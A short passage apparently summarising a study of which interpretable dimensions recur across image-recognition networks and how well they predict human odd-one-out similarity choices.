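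The researchers could not explain universality by a model's design, size, accuracy or amount of training data. However, models with more universal dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the halves is statistically reliable, but both figures are far below the 64% that SPoSE achieves after training on such choices.

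The study used only kinds of models that people have found useful, and its photographs show everyday objects. Some dimensions may recur because people trained the networks on similar images for similar purposes.

A dimension's universality is almost uncorrelated with how much it contributes to a model's similarities (correlation 0.01). A researcher who kept only the dimensions that recur and are easy to name would therefore discard much of what determines how similar two images are in a particular network.
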